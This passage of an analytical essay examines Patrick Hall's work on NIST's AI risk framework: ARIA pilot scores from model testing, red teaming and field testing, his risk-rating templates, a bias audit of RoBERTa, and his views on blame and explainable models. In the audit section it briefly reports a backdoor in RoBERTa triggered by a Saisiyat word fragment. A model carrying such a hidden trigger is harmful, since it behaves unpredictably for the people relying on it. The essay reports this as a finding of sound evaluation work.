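The paper and the pilot report contain the same scores for three applications. For comparison, the last column below shows a simple average, which NIST did not use.

| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing | Overall score (maximum) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| TV summariser | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
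| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

Red teaming determines the travel planner's overall score, field testing determines the TV summariser's, and model testing determines the meal planner's. Someone who saw only the overall scores might assume that they measured the same thing.

The TV summariser's scores show why it can help to keep the lower levels of the tree. Field testers' answers gave it 0.0 for revealing spoilers, while annotators who read the field-testing conversations gave it 3.26 for guardrail violations. Part of the difference may come from cases where the application withheld information it should have shared. Some users may also have seen a spoiler without recognising it, since they had not watched the later episodes. A satisfaction survey alone would miss such spoilers, and a benchmark would not show that users had failed to notice them.

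### How much evidence the scores rest on

Greenberg and colleagues used questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers, and annotations of 196 sessions. The pilot report includes 508 conversations, probably because it covers the whole pilot, while their paper covers three applications. Kennedy and colleagues' figure of 457 red teamers is the number who enrolled, while the 51 are those whose answers went into the scores.

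The pilot had 19 field testers across three applications, so a few unusual answers could change a result considerably. CoRIx does not yet include a measure of uncertainty, so a reader cannot tell whether a score of 2.80 is meaningfully different from one of 3.39. Greenberg and colleagues therefore say that the scores should not be used to rank models. They are considering methods such as bootstrapping, which involves repeatedly drawing random samples from the existing data to see how much a result varies.

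They also list formal validation of CoRIx as future work. Until that is done, there is little basis for assuming that an application with a score of 6 will cause more trouble in real use than one with a score of 3. NIST also decided which questions counted towards validity and reliability only after testing had finished, so the data could have influenced the choice. It plans to make this decision during the design stage in future. The applications date from 2024, so the pilot is more useful as a trial of the method than as a guide to current products.

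### The case for testing with people, and its cost

Hall and 19 co-authors made a broader case for this kind of evaluation in the position paper *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025). The paper distinguishes first-order effects, a system's immediate outputs, from second-order effects, the longer-term results of people using it. A benchmark can show whether an AI assistant summarises a document accurately, but not whether staff who rely on the assistant do better work, because that depends on how they interpret its summaries and act on them.

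They recommend red teaming to discover possible failures and field testing to find out how common those failures are in regular use. Models sometimes score well on benchmarks because the questions were in their training data. This is less likely in field testing because a developer can't easily anticipate what thousands of people will type.

Schwartz and colleagues acknowledge that many people in the field see this kind of testing as slow and resource-intensive. A field test needs several sessions over days or weeks, a way to assign participants at random, ethical safeguards, and a platform that may have to support hundreds or thousands of people. Red teamers may also need psychological support if their work exposes them to violent or abusive material. No existing institution was set up to do all this, so Schwartz and colleagues propose shared testing hubs with experts from universities,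 companies and civil society. They caution that even feedback from thousands of people would not automatically reveal AI's effects on employment or democracy.

By this standard, the pilot was a modest first step. Its instructions describe one conversation per scenario, which is too little to show how people's habits change. NIST asked field testers whether they would prepare the recommended meal or use the application again, but left those answers out of the CoRIx score. The published numbers therefore mostly measure the quality of the conversations rather than their consequences.

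### ARIA since the pilot

NIST had planned a first full evaluation for spring 2025. The programme's resources page, *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI*, lists pilot documents, general material such as an FAQ, and a recording of the November 2024 workshop, but no results from a full evaluation.

NIST has since produced the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, dated September 2026, which Hall co-wrote. According to its abstract, the manual outlines the components needed to evaluate an application with the ARIA approach, which suggests NIST wants other organisations to be able to run such tests themselves.

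NIST is also pursuing other approaches to evaluation. In July, Kelley's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) reported on a programme that grades models with data reserved for the purpose. Developers who take part will learn how their models compare with competing systems, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. ARIA's authors advised against using their pilot scores for this kind of comparison. In August, NIST released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) and took comments until 6 October.

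## How Hall uses the framework and where he finds it weak

Besides his research for NIST, Hall has written templates and a book, audited models, and taught others to use the framework. He recommends it warmly in interviews, but he doubts that voluntary guidance can change how technology companies work.

### Templates for generative AI

In *Generative AI Risk Management Resources* (2024), Hall and Daniel Atherton, who had also worked together on NIST's glossary, provide free material that organisations can use to write their own procedures. They aligned it with the April 2024 draft of the generative AI profile.

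The first part connects the profile's twelve risks to the seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and to risk categories that banks already use. Confabulation, for example, comes under model, operational and reputational risk, so a bank can assign it to departments that already handle those risks. The rest covers tests, controls, ways to rate risks, and example plans for low-, medium- and high-risk systems.

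To rate a risk, an organisation estimates how much damage an incident would do and how often it would happen. Hall and Atherton adapted their scales from an older NIST guide to risk assessment. A high likelihood can mean 10 to 100 incidents a year, moderate can mean 1 to 10, and very low can mean less than one every ten years. The two ratings together give the level of risk:

| Likelihood | Very low impact | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact | Very high impact |
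|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| High | Very low | Low | Moderate | High | Very high |
| Moderate | Very low | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Low | Very low | Low | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Very low | Very low | Very low | Very low | Low | Low |

For a low-risk system, Hall and Atherton suggest only model testing, mostly with benchmarks. They add red teaming for medium-risk systems, and structured experiments and human feedback for high-risk ones.

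Suppose a lender's chatbot has 10,000 conversations a year and gets the terms of a loan wrong in 2% of them, or 200. The lender rates the impact as high because a customer who acts on a wrong answer could suffer a major financial loss. If one in ten customers who get a wrong answer acts on it, there will be 20 incidents a year. The likelihood is then high, the risk is high, and the lender should run a field test with people. If only one in a hundred acts on it, there will be two incidents, the risk is moderate, and red teaming is enough. But a benchmark can't measure how many customers act on wrong answers. The lender might have to run a field test just to learn whether one is needed, so a cautious lender would start by assuming the one-in-ten rate.

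The matrix also gives little weight to rare disasters. A system that could cause several catastrophes at once, but less than once in ten years, counts as low-risk and gets only model testing. Hall and Atherton offer the matrix as an example, and an organisation with such a system would be wise to change the matrix.

For each control, they list the NIST actions it supports. Access control, which limits a system to authorised users, has three, including MS-2.7-030. That identifier comes from the longer draft, so anyone using the list today has to match the controls to NIST's actions again. The actions are also spread unevenly across the controls, with more than 100 listed for the one on the origins of training data.

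Hall and Atherton acknowledge two larger gaps. They provide no higher-level policy language to tie the material together, and no method for estimating business risk, such as monetary losses, from test results. The second gap matters a good deal by Hall's own standard, since he told The AI Fundamentalists that people evaluating AI should think about money and laws instead of benchmark scores.

### A book, audits and teaching

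Hall wrote *Machine Learning for High-Risk Applications* (2023) with James Curtis and Parul Pandey. They finished it in April, three months after NIST released version 1.0 of the framework. Hall said on the podcast that the book brought together his work on governance, explainable models, bias testing, model validation and security. These subjects fit the Govern function and several subcategories of Measure, including 2.5 on validity, 2.7 on security and 2.11 on bias. Both the book and the framework address what happens when people use a system, an approach Hall calls "outcomes focused" and NIST calls sociotechnical.

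Hall worked on IQT Labs' (2022) audit of RoBERTa, an open-source language model. IQT Labs was part of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. Its auditors searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures, for earlier problems with language models. Hall's firm, BNH.AI, helped them define general categories of bias and draw up a high-level plan for testing it. IQT Labs' *Saisiyat is where it is at! Auditing multi-lingual AI models* describes one test in which a multilingual version of the model had to find the characters in novels.

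The auditors found that RoBERTa tended to assign negative sentiment to rare names. A company that used it to sort customer messages might therefore treat people with rare names as angrier than they were. The auditors also found a backdoor based on a fragment of a word from Saisiyat, a language spoken in Taiwan.

There is little evidence that this audit applied the bias guidance Hall had co-written nine months earlier. In *Five key lessons for auditing AI*, IQT Labs named a different guide for its audits, the AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community. Its auditors looked at ethics, bias, security and user experience, which fits NIST's broad view of bias, but they could have done so without NIST's guidance. According to IQT Labs' *Interrogating RoBERTa*, Hall and Andrew Burt had also provided legal input for its first audit, of a deepfake detector called FakeFinder. A team of two found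 security vulnerabilities and a racial bias in how well the tool identified fake videos.

In 2023 Hall, Tabassi, Schwartz and three others presented a tutorial on the framework at FAccT, a research conference on fairness, accountability and transparency. They wrote in their abstract that some of the risk comes from the organisations that build AI, where people make decisions under particular incentives, as well as from data and algorithms.

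Two years later, Hall led an hour-long roundtable on organisational obstacles to adopting the framework with Andrew Gamino-Cheong, a co-founder of Trustible, which sells AI governance software. The roundtable was part of a conference held by TRAILS (2025), a research institute for trustworthy AI. Hall's fullest public account of those obstacles is in his interviews.

### Why he expects banks to adapt and technology firms to struggle

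Hall gives two reasons for trusting NIST's guidance. NIST doesn't sell AI products, unlike most organisations that offer advice on responsible AI, and it asks the public for comments and works through them. The generative AI profile partly supports the second reason. NIST cut about half of the suggested actions after the comment period, but did not add the one on data minimisation that Hugging Face wanted. Having no products to sell also doesn't protect NIST from political pressure, as the White House's instruction to remove certain topics from the framework shows.

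Hall expects large banks to have the least trouble with the framework because they already practise model risk management. Martin Stanley, a co-author of the generative AI profile, supports this view. He said the framework "shares a lot of DNA" with Federal Reserve guidance on models, according to FedScoop.

In Fiddler's *Legal Frontiers of AI with Patrick Hall*, a 2023 interview, Hall said the largest banks put one person in charge of model risk, with a large staff and budget. That person reports to the board's risk committee instead of the technology department, earns bonuses when the models work well, and can lose the job when they don't. He contrasted this with the many directors of responsible AI he had met who had no staff or budget and reported to the technology side.

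Hall thinks technology companies will find it hardest to document their models, put names on their work and hold people accountable for results. Other evidence suggests these difficulties are partly practical. GovAI's *Comments on NIST's Draft Profile on Generative AI* noted that some AI developers did not yet have internal audit functions or defined levels of risk tolerance. Koerner and Rao Narla (2025), in *Using Privacy Infrastructure to Kickstart AI Governance*, called adoption "challenging and onerous" and said the work often falls to privacy engineers whose employers have more or less volunteered them for it. Such companies may want to follow the framework but lack the staff.

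On the podcast, Hall said that changing the culture would take a stick, such as enforcement by the Federal Trade Commission or the Securities and Exchange Commission, and that "NIST is simply not that stick." He thought the framework could still contribute to slow change as part of a larger system. He had made a similar argument to Fiddler, calling competition the main barrier to responsible AI and regulation the main thing that speeds it up.

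The banks are good evidence for this, since they built their practices under supervision. But Hall told Fiddler that only about half of BNH.AI's clients came from heavily regulated industries. The rest sought help without that pressure, although some were large multinationals preparing for the EU's AI Act. Enforcement seems to motivate companies more strongly, but they also act because they expect a law or fear an expensive failure.

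### Accountability and blame

Hall went further on the podcast and argued that real governance is impossible in a "blame-free" culture, because someone has to take the blame when things go wrong. He used Google as his example. In an exam, he asks his students who is responsible if everyone is responsible, and expects the answer "no one".

Engineers have good reasons for reviewing failures without blame. John Lunney and Sue Lueder explained in Google's book *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016) that a blameless review looks for the causes of an incident without accusing a person or team of bad behaviour. People who expect punishment tend to hide their mistakes, and the organisation then can't fix whatever made those mistakes likely. Similarly, US pilots can report their own errors confidentially to a system run by NASA, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations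 that they report promptly.

Hall is president of the board of the AI Incident Database, and he told Fiddler that its most important purpose is to stop developers from repeating past failures. His example was Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot that made insulting remarks about groups of people in 2021, years after Microsoft had shut down its chatbot Tay for the same reason. He also hopes the prospect of bad publicity will discourage the riskiest launches. The two aims can conflict, because a company that fears bad publicity has a reason not to disclose its failures.

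Separating responsibility from punishment narrows the disagreement. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects older applicants because its test data contained too few of them. A blameless review might find that nobody had the job of checking the data. The lender would still need to give that job to a named person with the authority to delay a launch. GOVERN 2.1 calls for clear responsibilities of this kind and does not mention blame. The bank's chief of model risk can also lose a bonus over a bad model without anyone punishing the engineer who reported the fault.

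Hall's claim is therefore too broad, but his case for a named person with real authority is still sound. He also suggested to Fiddler that people should be told how a system reached a decision about them and have a timely way to appeal. This suggestion does not depend on blame, and the framework covers appeals under MEASURE 3.3.

### Explainable models and MEASURE 2.9

Hall also said on the podcast that the framework tells organisations to use explainable models. He contrasted these with "black boxes", whose reasoning people cannot follow directly.

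The framework's text is less demanding than Hall's version. Under MEASURE 2.9, the model should be "explained, validated, and documented" and its output interpreted in context. An organisation could do this for a black-box model by adding an explanation afterwards. NIST's generative AI profile, which Hall co-wrote, suggests techniques for doing so in action MS-2.9-001, including gradient-based attributions, which estimate how much each part of an input affected the output, and surrogate models, which are simpler models that imitate the original. NIST's Playbook is closer to Hall's version because it suggests inherently explainable approaches where possible, but its suggestions are optional.

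Hall's practical argument for explainable models is stronger than his reading of the text. Data scientists often choose a black box because it has a slightly higher AUC. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a borrower who defaults, above a random negative one. Hall complained that data scientists choose the black box even when the difference in AUC is in the fourth or fifth decimal place, and that they ignore variance, which is how much a result would change with a different sample.

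A lender might test two models on 10,000 past loans, of which 1,000 ended in default. If a model's AUC is 0.80, a standard formula gives a standard error of about 0.009. The comparison is more precise than that because both models would be tested on the same loans. But even if their AUC estimates had a correlation of 0.99, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.001. A lead of 0.0001 is about a tenth of that, so the lender would have no good reason to prefer the black box.

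This argument works best for data in tables, such as income and repayment history. It does not give the lender an explainable substitute for a language model that summarises documents. Hall would keep generative AI out of high-stakes decisions and use an explainable classifier for those.

### His own conflicts of interest

Hall said listeners should be a little suspicious of people who promote responsible AI while selling it. His praise of NIST relies on that standard, which should also apply to him.

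Hall receives a grant for research that supports the framework, and his consultancy advises companies on AI risk. The free templates he wrote with Atherton include an address for commercial support. His CV also lists a patent application on testing and documenting algorithmic systems and, since 2024, a seat on the advisory board of Humane Intelligence, the non-profit that delivered ARIA's red-teaming exercise. More demand for AI governance could bring him more work. He came close to saying so on the podcast, where he called the spread of generative AI "almost sort of good news" for risk management.

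Hall is open about these ties. He told the podcast's listeners that he was a grantee, the host named his firm when introducing him, and GW School of Business mentions his NIST research and his links to advisory firms in the same sentence. Disclosure lets people take a conflict of interest into account but doesn't remove it, so his claims about the framework deserve the same checking as a vendor's, particularly where they favour the audits and documentation he sells.

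### What he thought AI could do in 2024

Hall gave the podcast interview in late July 2024, the week NIST published the generative AI profile. He called AI systems "memorizing and calculating technologies" that could not reason, judge or take account of the physical world. He said language models were not creative, because they were large regressions that predicted an average response.

That description was too simple even then. A language model assigns probabilities to many possible next words, and developers train it further to give answers that people or automated checks rate highly. It does not have to produce the most ordinary answer.

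Mathematical results from autumn 2026 have made his view outdated, because memorising and calculating describe them poorly. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described OpenAI's AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about how closely computers can approximate the best answer to hard optimisation problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said that the proof introduces a completely new construction. That month, Anthropic announced in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* that one of its models had found, with no human input, the core of a new algorithm that refutes a well-known hypothesis.

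Hall also doubted that AI could tell people how to make weapons or carry out "impossible hacks". He put intellectual property infringement first among the risks for a company adopting generative AI. He suspected that large companies had an incentive to talk about less realistic dangers instead.

His doubts about hacking no longer hold. The UK AI Security Institute (December 2026), in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, reported that both OpenAI models compromised a hardened simulated company network in every completed run without human help, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access. A real attack could be harder, but hacking now belongs on any list of serious AI risks.

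The public evidence on weapons is less direct. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), the generally available version of its latest model has strong biology safeguards, and organisations in fields such as biomedical research must apply for the other version. This shows that a leading developer takes the danger seriously, but it doesn't show how much a model would help an attacker.

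The profile Hall co-wrote includes weapons information and information security among its twelve risks but does not rank them. In it, NIST noted research from the time that found language models gave little help with biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, so Hall's doubts about weapons were closer to the profile than they first appear. His templates with Atherton also cover both risks and advise measuring how much a model adds to information people can already get elsewhere.

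### Testing in real use

Hall's case for testing AI in real use holds even if the AI works well. On the podcast he discussed police officers who stopped using their own judgement after facial recognition software identified a suspect, and arrested people decades older than the person in the picture. A more accurate system would make fewer mistakes, but officers might check its matches less often. To find out whether wrongful arrests rise or fall, someone has to study the officers and the software together.

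Greater capability does change which other tests an organisation needs. A field test with ordinary customers would probably not reveal that a model can break into a company's network, because few customers would try. Experts have to look for dangerous abilities directly, as the UK institute did. The need for these expert tests is another reason to revise the matrix in Hall and Atherton's templates, which can require very little testing when a potential catastrophe is rare.

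Hall's more recent statements concern measurement and adoption more than the limits of AI. The GW School of Business appointed him its first Chief AI Officer in November 2025 to support staff as the technology changes (GW School of Business, 2025). In an undated talk abstract, *Measuring AI Performance and Risk in the Real World*, Hall recommends combining "a few benchmarks" with red teaming, user feedback and incident reviews. This is milder than his attacks on benchmarks in 2024, although his templates from that year already used benchmarks at every level of risk. He does not return to what AI can or cannot do in the abstract.

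He also describes CoRIx, the scoring instrument from the ARIA pilot, as having error bars "baked in", but the scores published from the pilot have no error bars.
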